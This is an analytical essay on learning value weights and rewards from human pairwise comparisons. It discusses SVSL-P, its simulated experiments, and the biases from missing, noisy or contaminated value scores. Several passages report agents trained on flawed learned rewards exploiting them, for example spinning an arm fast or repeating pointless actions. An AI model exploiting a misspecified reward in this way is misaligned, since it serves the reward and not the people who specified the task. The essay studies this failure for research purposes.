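The merging rule in step 4 compares weights instead of preferences, so it merges groups at (0.50, 0.50) and (0.54, 0.46) even if their members disagree about many pairs that nearly tie. It keeps groups at (0.10, 0.90) and (0.20, 0.80) apart even if no available pair of trajectories distinguishes them. The threshold also depends on the units of the learned scores.

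### The multipliers that put the grounding first

In step 5, SVSL-P minimises

L = L_overall − L_separation + λ₁L₁ + … + λₘLₘ.

L_overall is the average loss when people's overall comparisons are predicted with their group's weights. L_separation measures how much the groups' predicted answers differ. Conciseness itself changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so L_separation uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. L₁ to Lₘ are the average losses on the alignment comparisons for each value, and the multipliers λ₁ to λₘ determine how much each of those losses counts. The loss for one comparison is again the cross-entropy, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

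The supplement to the 2026 work prints both formulas differently, apparently by mistake. Its loss has log p in both terms, so it simplifies to −log p whatever the person answers, and training would push the model to favour the first trajectory in every pair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' journal paper on individual agents gives the correct loss, with log(1 − p) in the second term, although its pseudocode seems to omit the leading minus sign.

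The other misprint is a minus sign before the multiplied alignment losses. Minimising the expression with that sign would make the grounding worse, because larger alignment errors would lower the total. The supplement's pseudocode adds these losses, as in the formula for L above. Only the plus sign matches the stated aim of giving coherence priority.

As in the train study, the algorithm raises the penalty on a value only while that value's coherence is below the best level so far. When a batch exceeds that level, the algorithm moves the level only 1% of the way to the new result, so one batch that scores high by chance has little influence.

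All multipliers start at 1. After each update, the algorithm finds the value whose coherence is furthest below its record and raises its multiplier by 0.05 times that value's loss. With a loss of 0.4, the multiplier rises by 0.02, and 100 such updates would take it from 1 to about 3. The multiplier slowly decays if coherence stays at its record.

Without the record, the multipliers would keep rising, because the loss on strict answers, which are coded as 0.1 and 0.9, can't fall below about 0.33 even when the model ranks every pair correctly.

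### How overall choices change the value scores

The multipliers give alignment comparisons priority, but they don't stop overall comparisons from changing the grounding. The algorithm adjusts the reward networks to reduce the whole of L, including the loss on overall comparisons. For one pair, let dₖ be the first trajectory's lead on value k. The two kinds of comparison contribute these gradients for dₖ:

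Overall comparison: (p − y) wₖ

Alignment comparison: λₖ (pₖ − yₖ)

Here pₖ and yₖ are the predicted and actual answers about value k. When the model fails to predict an overall choice, every value's score therefore changes, and the most heavily weighted value's score changes most.

Suppose a person in a group with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 prefers the first of two trajectories. The algorithm codes this choice as 0.9, but the model gave it only a 40% chance, so the overall comparison pushes up the first trajectory's score on value 2, relative to the second's, with a strength of (0.9 − 0.4) × 0.3 = 0.15. The same person says the second trajectory serves value 2 better. The algorithm codes this as 0.1, and the model gives the first trajectory a 15% chance on that value, so the alignment comparison pushes the relative score down with a strength of 0.05 times the multiplier. With a multiplier of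 1, the upward push is stronger, and the model shrinks a difference in value 2 that the person reported. The two pushes balance at a multiplier of 3.

Coherence depends only on which trajectory scores higher, so the multipliers react only when the overall choices reverse a ranking. The difference between two scores can change a lot without affecting coherence. If passengers like driving along a river, for example, the network may learn to exaggerate the comfort of riverside roads that are already slightly more comfortable than others. The model would then predict choices better, but its comfort score would partly measure scenery.

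Blocking these gradients would keep the value scores independent of overall choices, but in the Swiss train study, fixing the grounding first made the model fit people's choices worse.

The separation term affects both the reward networks and the weights. It lowers L whenever two groups' predictions move apart, even if their members' answers don't differ that much. The loss on overall comparisons counteracts this, but the learned groups may still look more different from each other than their members are.

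### The simulated societies

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested SVSL-P on simulated people in two environments. The first, Firefighters, has two values, professionalism and proximity. The second, Multivalued Car, comes from the 2026 paper by Rodríguez-Soto and co-authors on an agent that obeys norms and ranked values. In it, a car drives through a grid of roads to a destination. Reaching the destination serves achievement, respecting pedestrians serves safety, and avoiding bumpy areas serves comfort. Drives vary greatly in length, so the researchers used a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward 69 steps ahead counts half as much as an immediate one.

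To create the simulated people, the researchers trained an Envelope Q-learning agent on the true rewards and tried 50 evenly spaced sets of weights. They kept one set for each distinct policy on the Pareto front the agent found, which gave 5 sets in Firefighters and 14 in the car environment. They assigned each set to three people in Firefighters and two in the car environment, for totals of 15 and 28 people.

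For each person, the researchers generated 200 trajectories. Of these, 80% followed the best policy for that person's weights, with one action in ten replaced by a random one, and the other 20% followed a random policy. They drew 200 pairs from these trajectories for overall comparisons and 200 for each value. They used half of the comparisons for training and half for testing.

All the simulated people share one grounding and combine values by a weighted sum, as the method assumes. The experiments therefore test whether SVSL-P can recover a society that fits its model, and they don't cover people who disagree about what safety means.

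The researchers ran each method with 10 random seeds and compared SVSL-P with three others:

- Envelope Q-learning with the true rewards shows what is achievable when nobody has to learn the grounding.
- SVSL uses only the stored comparisons. The researchers trained an agent on its learned rewards afterwards.
- PbMORL has no groups of its own, so the researchers tried as many evenly spaced sets of weights as there were people. They assigned each person to the set that best predicted their choices and dropped the unused sets.

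### Measuring a set of policies

The researchers scored the groups' policies on the true rewards, using two measures of a whole set of policies. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the policies' scores. With two values, it is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0) and two policies score (6, 5) and (7, 4), their rectangles have areas of 30 and 28 and overlap by 24, so the hypervolume is 34. It increases when policies improve or when a new policy offers a trade-off that the others lack. A policy that scores no higher than the reference point on at least one value adds nothing.

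*Maximum utility loss* is the most that someone with any possible set of weights could lose by choosing from the learned policies instead of the true front. For each set of weights, the loss is the best weighted total on the true front minus the best among the learned policies. If the true front consists of the two policies above and an agent has learned only one policy, scoring (6, 4.5), someone who cares only about value 2 loses 0.5. Someone who cares only about value 1 loses 1, which is the maximum.

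The table shows averages over the ten runs. The coherence figures are for professionalism and proximity in Firefighters, and for achievement, safety and comfort in the car environment. Hypervolume in the car environment is in units of 100,000.

| Environment and method | Groups | Representativeness | Coherence | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 0 | 46.65 |
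| Firefighters, PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 31.39 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 38.83 | 0.17 |
| Car, SVSL | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 0.475 | 18.56 |
| Car, PbMORL | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 1.191 | 1.78 |
| Car, SVSL-P | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 1.175 | 1.52 |

With the true rewards, Envelope Q-learning reached hypervolumes of 40.52 in Firefighters and 1.233 in the car environment.

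In Firefighters, SVSL-P did better than PbMORL on every measure in the table. It mispredicted 3.2% of overall preferences, compared with 7.8% for PbMORL, and it usually found four of the five kinds of people. PbMORL most often found two groups, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute to a reward vector that was not detailed enough to tell people apart.

The results in the car environment were less clear. SVSL-P had higher representativeness and much higher coherence on safety, but PbMORL had a slightly larger hypervolume. SVSL-P's 0.26 advantage in maximum utility loss was small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was above 0.6 for both methods.

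Comfort was the hardest value to learn. SVSL-P's comfort score disagreed with people's judgements of comfort on about a quarter of the pairs, whereas the model mispredicted only 9% of their overall preferences. The learned weight for comfort applies to this score, so it may not reflect how much people value comfort itself. Ties may explain some of the errors. Two drives that avoid every bump are equally comfortable, but a neural network rarely gives two different drives exactly the same score.

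### Accurate predictions and useless policies

The most instructive result is SVSL's failure in Firefighters, where its policies had a hypervolume of zero in every run, so none of them scored above zero on both values. Yet SVSL predicted 91.5% of held-out overall preferences, less than one percentage point below PbMORL. The ratio that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use to balance representativeness and conciseness was also 0.074 for both methods.

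The maximum utility loss for these policies was 46.65. The best weighted totals in Firefighters lie between about 5 and 7.5, so this loss implies a total near −40. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the lowest reward for a step is −1, so the simulated firefighter must have spent most of the episode on pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty building, or on actions that left the firefighter incapacitated.

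Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that the rewards learned by SVSL did not generalise to the environment's dynamics. Most of the stored trajectories came from nearly optimal policies, which typically finish the task in about ten steps. A network can rank such trajectories well and still misjudge behaviour that rarely appears among them. If it scored a pointless action at 0.15 instead of −1, for example, repeating that action 50 times would earn 7.5, as much as the best firefighting. An agent trained on this reward would learn to spend the whole episode repeating the action.

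The held-out comparisons couldn't reveal the problem because they came from the same mix of trajectories as the training data. They tested whether the model could rank typical behaviour, but training a policy is a search for whatever behaviour the model scores highest. If the model overrates something anywhere in the environment, the search is likely to find it.

Asking people new questions during training can correct such errors. Once the agent starts repeating a pointless action, some pairs in the next round show it, people reject it, and the updated network scores it lower. PbMORL also uses new questions during training, and it too avoided SVSL's failure.

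However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking about the agent's own behaviour. SVSL learned from 100 pairs for each of 15 people, or 1,500 pairs in total, with a separate sample of the same size for each value. SVSL-P had the same data plus, by my calculation from its settings below, about 880 times as many further pairs. Giving SVSL an equally large set of comparisons between arbitrary trajectories would separate the effect of better-targeted questions from that of more data.

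### Learned weights and the true front

The main results compare predictions and policies with the truth, but they don't compare the learned weights with the true ones. This matters if people want to read the weights as a description of a society's priorities.

Good policies are weak evidence of accurate weights. In Firefighters, the researchers tried 50 sets of weights and found only five distinct policies on the front, so the same policy can be best over a wide range of weights. In one plotted run, SVSL-P's four groups had professionalism weights of about 0, 0.32, 0.55 and 1. Even comparing the learned weights directly with the true ones could mislead, because the learned scores may have different units. A fair test would first rescale each learned score to match the true one and adjust the weights accordingly.

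The policies were close to optimal but often not exactly optimal. In Firefighters, 47.1% of the policies for SVSL-P's groups lay exactly on the true front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. The average maximum utility loss of 0.17 is small next to totals of 5 or more, so most of the other policies were probably close to the front. In some runs, a group's policy was slightly less efficient than the policy for a set of weights that no group held.

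Sometimes two groups with different preferences ended up with the same policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask whether the algorithm should merge such groups. If an agent only has to act, merging them would lose nothing in that environment. But the groups may disagree about trajectories that neither would choose, and this could matter if a change in the environment made the shared policy impossible.

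The value scores in the learned grounding are also hard to interpret, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues already listed as a limitation in the 2025 study. SVSL-P represents each value with a network that has three hidden layers of 128 neurons, so people can interpret the value weights but not the scores they multiply.

### The cost in answers

The settings for Firefighters imply a very large number of questions. SVSL-P runs for 200,000 time steps and asks new questions every 500, which makes 400 rounds. With 11 people and 300 pairs in each round, the total is

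400 × 11 × 300 = 1,320,000 person-pair queries.

This figure is calculated from the published settings; the researchers do not report it. It comes to 88,000 pairs for each of the 15 simulated people. Each pair requires one overall judgement and two alignment judgements, which makes almost 4 million answers in all. At ten seconds a pair, each person would need about 244 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. By comparison, the travellers in the Swiss train study made nine choices each. The same calculation for the car environment gives 750,000 person-pair queries, from 250 rounds with 15 people each judging 200 pairs per round.

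Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe SVSL-P's feedback as less intensive than PbMORL's because people answer only about their own preferences and their understanding of each value. This makes each question easier, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers. PbMORL's settings in Firefighters imply 500 rounds with 10 sets of weights and 300 pairs, or 1.5 million answers. That is less than half the number SVSL-P collects.

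SVSL-P may not need all of these answers. In Firefighters, it stores at most 10,000 new person-pair entries, about three rounds' worth, and discards older ones. Keeping answers longer could reduce the number of questions, but old answers would increasingly concern behaviour the agent no longer produces. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will require fewer queries. Computing time is a much smaller obstacle, since five runs of their longest experiment took about seven hours on a laptop.

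## How missing and badly measured values distort the weights

Learned weights describe a person's priorities only if the list of values is complete and each score measures the value in its label. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, assume that someone has already listed all the relevant values. If either condition fails, the fitting procedure still returns non-negative weights that sum to one, but they can be badly wrong, however many answers people give. Roadworld had a different problem. Its grounding was correct, but several sets of weights fitted the same routes.

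The numerical examples here are first-order illustrations that treat a person's overall lead for one option, U = w · d, as observable and estimate the weights by linear regression. Real answers show only which option is ahead, so a logistic fit behaves somewhat differently. Unless stated otherwise, the true leads on each value have mean zero and variance one, and are uncorrelated.

### A missing value

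Suppose that a traveller cares about speed, comfort and low cost, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Faster routes tend to have tolls, so a route's lead on low cost equals −0.6 times its lead on speed, plus unrelated variation e. The traveller's overall lead is then

U = 0.25 d_speed + 0.25 d_comfort + 0.5 (−0.6 d_speed + e)

= −0.05 d_speed + 0.25 d_comfort + 0.5 e.

If the designer leaves cost off the list, the regression gives speed a coefficient of −0.05 and comfort 0.25. Value weights can't be negative, so the best permitted weights are 0 for speed and 1 for comfort, even though this traveller cares about both equally.

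*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the textbook formula for this *omitted-variable bias*. The error in a listed value's coefficient equals the missing value's weight times the slope from regressing the missing value on the listed one. Here that is 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3, which more than cancels speed's own weight of 0.25. A missing value therefore lowers a listed value's coefficient if the two conflict and raises it if they rise together. If fast routes were usually cheap, with a slope of 0.6, speed's coefficient would be 0.55 and the weights would be about 0.69 and 0.31.

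The weights of 0 for speed and 1 for comfort also assume that the method can adjust its noise parameter β. If β is fixed and the weights must sum to one, the least-squares fit is about 0.35 for speed and 0.65 for comfort. As in the rota example, the weight on speed comes from the fixed β, not from the traveller's priorities.

### What changes in a logistic fit

In a linear regression, the leftover variation e is unrelated to speed and comfort, so it doesn't bias their weights. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) notes that random assignment protects a linear estimate, but not a logistic one, from bias due to omitted variables. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) explains that this happens because omitting a predictor increases the unexplained variation, but a logit model fixes the size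 of that variation, so the remaining coefficients shrink.

Suppose the traveller's β is 10 and low cost also has a variance of one. Multiplying the linear coefficients by β gives −0.5 for speed and 2.5 for comfort. Under a standard approximation for normally distributed e, both shrink to about two-fifths of their size, or −0.2 and 1. Their ratio stays the same, so rescaling the weights to sum to one removes the shrinkage, unless the method fixes β.

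Ratios of coefficients are therefore more reliable than the raw coefficients, but they can still be wrong. In a simulation with unobserved variables, *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (2018) reports average errors of about 34% and 39% in a logit model's two coefficients and 21% in their ratio.

Shrinkage can also hide the direction of the bias. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) points out that even when a missing factor rises with a listed one, the listed factor's coefficient can be too low. This would happen to the traveller if fast routes were usually cheap. Speed's true logistic coefficient is 2.5, the missing value raises it to 5.5, and shrinkage lowers it to about 2.2. The raw coefficient is then too small, even though speed's share of the weight is too large.

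### Finding a missing value

A researcher can look for a missing value by examining the residuals, the differences y − p between actual and predicted answers. If the list of values is complete, the residuals should be unrelated to every other attribute of the options. To test an unlisted attribute, such as price, the researcher calculates Σ (y − p) d for it. Apart from the factor β, this sum is the gradient from the fitting procedure, so a total far from zero means that adding the attribute would improve the fit. In the example, people would choose cheaper routes more often than the model predicts.

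A zero weight is also worth checking, which the researcher can do by refitting the model with negative weights allowed. Someone indifferent to speed should have a coefficient near zero, but this traveller's is slightly negative. Few people want a slower journey for its own sake, so a clearly negative coefficient suggests that speed is a proxy for something else.

Comparisons that vary one value at a time are more direct. If two routes differ only in speed, a weight of zero on speed implies that each would be chosen half the time. With β = 10, this traveller would choose a route with a speed lead of one about 92% of the time. But the traveller must know that the prices are equal. If the description leaves out price, they may assume that the faster route has a toll, and the comparison will repeat the original error.

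Researchers can also estimate the weights from several sets of options. In a region without tolls, where speed and cost are unrelated, the same traveller's estimated weights on speed and comfort would be equal. If a person's estimated weights change between regions but their priorities don't, something is probably missing from the list.

These tests work best when the researcher has some idea of what is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a test that doesn't require such a guess. The robot estimates β together with the weights on its known features, and treats β as a measure of how well those features explain the person's behaviour. If β is low for every set of weights, the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input. The method fixes the length of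 the weight vector because larger weights could otherwise compensate for a smaller β.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The results depended on what the researchers asked people to do:

- When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence.
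- When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the features, confidence was low for all weights.
- When people did the same from another starting position, some of their movements also avoided the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

The last result shows omitted-value bias in data from real people, which the confidence test failed to detect. The test can also raise a false alarm. When people kept the cup close to the table, a listed feature, they lowered it gradually, although lowering it immediately would have scored better under the robot's formula. A single demonstration gave an unclear result, but all 12 together were enough to identify the right feature.

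For pairwise comparisons, a low β could mean either that the list of values omits something the person cares about or that the person answers carelessly. Asking the same questions twice helps to separate these explanations, because a careless person will often contradict their earlier answers, while someone with an omitted value will usually repeat them.

### Adding a missing value

The simplest response to an unexplained choice is to learn nothing from it, which prevents some false learning but leaves the person's concern unmet. In a second study by Bobu and colleagues, 12 participants pushed the robot to correct its movements. When a correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's list, a robot that took its confidence into account came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every correction. When the feature was on the list, the two did not differ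 significantly.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) go further by having the robot ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The person gives *feature traces*, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away. The feature should be at least as strong in each state as in all later ones, so a trace of 20 states provides 190 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry model. The robot then adds the feature with an initial weight of zero and uses the original correction to update the weights.

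In tests with a robot arm and a simulated user study, this approach needed less human input and generalised better than learning a whole reward from demonstrations. However, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) later reported that, when features were missing, its own method outperformed two alternatives, including one that used feature traces. That comparison used simulated people and measured how well the robots learned tasks, but a designer who wants readable value weights still needs a separate score for the new concern.

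Adding a value to the list requires refitting all the weights. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, as implemented, updates only the weight of the feature that changes most, which is the new one just after the robot has learned it. That works if the existing weights are sound. But in the traveller's case, adding cost must also raise speed's weight from 0 to 0.25.

### A noisy measure

Suppose a traveller cares only about comfort and speed, with weights of 0.5 each. The speed score is exact, but the comfort score includes random error that accounts for half of its variance. The best linear estimate of one route's true comfort advantage over another is then half the measured advantage. Comfort's coefficient falls to 0.25 while speed's stays at 0.5, so the learned weights are about 1/3 and 2/3, and the measurement error makes comfort look half as important as speed.

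This effect is called *attenuation*. As *Scalar-on-function regression with measurement error in the functional regressors* (2026) describes for simple linear regression, measurement error pulls the coefficient towards zero, and more error pulls it further. The coefficient shrinks by the factor

true variance / (true variance + error variance).

Rescaling the comfort score to a variance of one would change the weights to about 0.41 and 0.59. This change of units would hide part of the problem without solving it.

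If two values are correlated, measurement error in one affects the coefficients of both, as *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) shows in a derivation for linear regression. With a correlation of 0.6 between true comfort and speed, the weights become about 0.22 for comfort and 0.78 for speed. Some of comfort's weight shifts to speed because the accurate speed score helps predict the part of comfort that the noisy score misses.

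Attenuation also occurs in models of choice. *Measurement error induced by locational uncertainty when estimating discrete choice models* (2019) simulated patients choosing between hospitals and randomly shifted their recorded locations. The larger the shifts, the closer the coefficient for distance came to zero. In a logistic fit, the comfort that the score misses also acts like an omitted value. It shrinks both coefficients by about the same factor, so the ratio of 1 to 2 remains roughly correct.

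Some errors don't cause attenuation. If a network's inputs don't include road surface, it may give smooth and bumpy roads the same average comfort score. Its scores then vary less than true comfort, whereas random error would make them vary more. If road surface is unrelated to the other values, a linear regression still gives comfort the right coefficient. Correcting for attenuation here would make comfort look too important, so researchers need to know which kind of error they have before correcting for it.

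### Checking and correcting for noise

Checking each score against alignment comparisons helps distinguish a noisy score from a value that matters little to the person. If the true differences between options and the measurement errors are normally distributed, a score with half its variance due to error ranks about 75% of pairs correctly.

In the car environment, the comfort score that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned with SVSL-P misranked about 25% of pairs, while each of the other two scores misranked less than 12%. If all the mistakes came from random error, error would make up about half of the variance in the comfort score and about an eighth in each of the others. Someone who cared equally about all three values would then appear to have weights of about 0.22 on comfort and 0.39 on each of the others. This estimate is rough because random error may not explain all the mistakes.

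Measuring the same value twice shows how much of a score is noise. Researchers could collect alignment comparisons from two panels and train a network on each. If the networks' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores equals the share of variance that isn't error. In the example, the correlation would be 0.5, and dividing comfort's coefficient of 0.25 by 0.5 gives the true weight of 0.5. If both panels share a misconception, the correlation will be too high and the correction too small.

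*Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) identifies four accepted corrections: regression calibration, multiple imputation, a Bayesian approach and SIMEX (simulation extrapolation). Regression calibration replaces the measured score with the best estimate of the true score. SIMEX adds more error to the score, measures how the coefficient changes, and extrapolates back to zero error.

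In the example, the error variance is 1 and comfort's coefficient is 0.25. Adding noise to raise the error variance to 2 and then 3 lowers the coefficient to about 0.167 and 0.125. A quadratic curve through these three points reaches 0.375 at zero error, which gives comfort a weight of about 0.43. This is closer to the true weight of 0.5 than the uncorrected 1/3, but it is still too low because the coefficient isn't a quadratic function of the error variance.

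*Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) reports that both regression calibration and SIMEX reduced bias in simulated logistic regressions. There are three main difficulties in applying such methods to value scores:

- SIMEX needs the size of the error, which, according to *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020), researchers must know already or estimate from a validation or reliability study.
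- Correction can do harm when there is little error. In logistic simulations of a related method, *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) found the clearest benefits with moderate or large errors. With small errors, the method overcorrected some estimates.
- Learned value scores all contain some error, but *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that very little work has applied SIMEX to errors in several variables at once.

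### A contaminated measure

A score can also pick up part of another value. Passengers may rate a quick journey as more comfortable simply because they liked arriving early. Suppose that the comfort score equals true comfort plus 0.6 times speed, and the traveller again gives both values a weight of 0.5. True comfort is then the comfort score x minus 0.6 d_speed, so

U = 0.5 (x − 0.6 d_speed) + 0.5 d_speed

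= 0.5 x + 0.2 d_speed.

After rescaling, the learned weights are about 0.71 for comfort and 0.29 for speed. The separate speed score gets less weight because the comfort score already includes some speed. For a traveller whose true weights are 0.7 for comfort and 0.3 for speed, speed's coefficient would be −0.12. Negative weights are not permitted, so the best weights would be 1 for comfort and 0 for speed, and speed would seem not to matter.

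With equal true weights, the contaminated score and the learned weights together reproduce the traveller's overall preferences perfectly, so a car that uses both would choose the right routes. The model leaves nothing out, so a logistic fit finds the same ratio without any shrinkage. Problems arise when someone interprets the weights or changes them. If the traveller asks for comfort and speed to count equally and a designer sets both weights to 0.5, the car maximises 0.5 times comfort plus 0.8 times speed, which is equivalent to weights of about 0.38 and 0.62.

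Alignment comparisons can expose the contamination. The contaminated score ranks about 83% of pairs correctly on comfort, but its mistakes all favour the faster route, whereas random errors would favour faster and slower routes equally often. A more precise test uses pairs that are equally comfortable but differ in speed. If one route leads by one unit on speed, the contaminated score gives it a lead of 0.6 on comfort, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 65% of people will call it more comfortable, compared with 50% without contamination. If people's ratings caused the problem, asking them again would reproduce it, so researchers should select these pairs by matching physical conditions such as seats, noise and road surface.

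A correlation between the comfort and speed scores doesn't prove contamination. Motorways may be both smoother and faster than side streets, in which case removing the whole correlation would also remove some true comfort from the score. The equally comfortable pairs avoid this problem because true comfort doesn't vary within them. They give a contamination factor of 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 times speed from the comfort score restores the true score and the equal weights.

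Contamination can also enter during training, when a method such as SVSL-P adjusts value scores to fit overall choices. In the Swiss train study, coherence was higher when the alignment penalties were stronger, which suggests that strong penalties reduce this contamination. But the alignment labels came from route data, so the study doesn't show whether penalties help when people's own ratings mix two values.

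### Accurate predictions with wrong weights

The usual test of a preference model is whether it predicts unseen answers. The table shows how often each faulty model would agree with the traveller's true preferences on new pairs of the same kind, assuming normally distributed leads. The weights for a missing value are listed in the order speed, comfort, cost, and the other weights in the order comfort, speed.

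| Fault | True weights | Learned weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost missing, slope of −0.6 on speed | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 68% |
| Cost missing, slope of 0.95 on speed | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.74, 0.26 | 94% |
| Half of the comfort score's variance is error | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.67 | 83% |
| Comfort score contains 0.6 of speed | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.29 | 100% |

A missing value is easy to notice when the listed values can't replace it, as in the first row. When speed closely tracks low cost, the model predicts 94% of preferences but gives speed almost three times the weight of comfort. If this model were applied to options where fast routes were expensive, with a slope of −0.95, its agreement would fall to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Held-out pairs that resemble the training data wouldn't reveal the problem, as with SVSL in Firefighters.

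When a score is noisy, choosing the model that predicts best favours the distorted weights over the true ones. With the noisy comfort score, the true weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would match the traveller's choice in only 80% of pairs, compared with 83% for the distorted weights. Relying less on an unreliable score improves prediction, but the resulting weight no longer measures how much the traveller cares about comfort.

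### Spurious features in learned rewards

The same faults occur in neural networks that learn a single reward without named values. In an early systematic study of the problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. They then trained some agents on the learned rewards and others on the true rewards.

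| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the failing behaviour higher totals than the successful behaviour, so poor training of the agents doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the data contained a slight correlation between fast joint movement and high reward. The network learned to give speed a small positive influence on the reward, so the agent spun its arm very fast to increase its reward. When the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically.

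That remedy didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was relevant to the task. In most training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network therefore learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance between them. As a result, moving the spoon behind the person's head scored higher than feeding them.

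In another feeding experiment, the agent succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network could observe everything that affected the preferences, but only 4.0% of the time when the network couldn't observe the food. The network gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth and to irrelevant arm movements, so the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the task was still possible and the learned reward caused the failures.

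Tien and colleagues found that noisy answers made the rewards worse without lowering test accuracy, and that a network with 99.5% validation accuracy could produce worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. In the itch-scratching task, adding data and using a larger network didn't solve the problem. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers gave the network an input that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. This supports grounding important concepts separately, although a network trained to score comfort could still rely on a spurious feature.

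*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) examines these errors in rewards learned from stored comparisons and relates them to cases where agents learn the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

More recent evidence supports asking people about gaps in the data. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a robot that detects which features the demonstrations have left unclear, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real robot arm, learning from these requests recovered the intended reward significantly better than learning from random requests or passively collected data.

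## Whether fixed linear weights fit human trade-offs

Most of the methods described so far assume that people combine their values as a weighted sum. If people don't, the learned weights can mislead even when the list of values is complete and each value is scored accurately.

### What a weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum has the same exchange rate between values in every context, however much of each value a person already has, so enough of one value can make up for any loss of another. It also ranks one option above the other in every pair, unless the two tie exactly.

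Suppose that someone scores journeys on safety and speed, in that order, and makes two choices:

- They choose (3, 3) over (2, 5).
- They choose (6, 5) over (7, 3).

In both pairs, one journey is safer by 1 and the other is faster by 2. The first choice requires a safety weight above 2/3 and the second requires one below 2/3, so no fixed weights reproduce both. The Bradley-Terry model fits best at 2/3, where it gives each answer a probability of 50%, as if the person were choosing at random rather than following a clear rule.

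At least two sensible rules produce these choices. The person may require a safety score of at least 3 and pick the faster journey when both options meet it. Or safety may have diminishing returns, so that going from 2 to 3 matters more than from 6 to 7. For example, scoring each journey as the logarithm of safety plus 0.1 times speed produces the same two choices.

Strict priority is easier to imitate. If safety always comes first, the smallest difference in safety is 0.1 and the largest difference in speed is 10, then any safety weight above about 0.99 gives the right choices. This threshold depends on the available options. As the smallest difference in safety shrinks, the required weight approaches 1, so no weight below 1 always works if the differences can be arbitrarily small.

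Priorities can also change with context. A driver may care about speed on the way to work and comfort with a baby asleep in the back. If the data don't record which journey each preference applies to, the fitted weights mix the two sets of priorities and may suit neither journey.

Incomparability is a different problem. Someone who can't choose between two careers may still be unable to choose after the salary for one rises slightly. If the careers had been exactly tied, the increase would have made that career the better choice, as it would in any weighted sum that counts salary.

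### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two values. No policy dominates the third, because each of the others is worse on one value. If the first value has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the policies' totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. The larger of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the third policy, a compromise between the other two, never has the highest total.

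On a graph of the scores, the compromise lies below the straight line between the two extremes, so it is outside the convex part of the Pareto front that weighted sums can reach. A compromise scoring (c, c) could tie with the extremes if c were 0.5, and could win only if c were higher.

A group that wants balance may prefer the compromise to either extreme. Preferring it to one extreme requires w to be below 0.45, and preferring it to the other requires w to be above 0.55, so no fixed weight fits both preferences. An agent trained on the best fit, 0.5, would choose one of the extremes, even though equal weights look like a good description of people who want balance. A tiny error in the estimate would determine which extreme it chose. A method that also estimated the noise parameter β would push it towards zero, as if the group were answering at random.

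Tests on simulated people can miss this failure. In the Firefighters experiment, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues took their simulated people's weights from policies on the convex part of the front, so none of those people wanted this kind of compromise.

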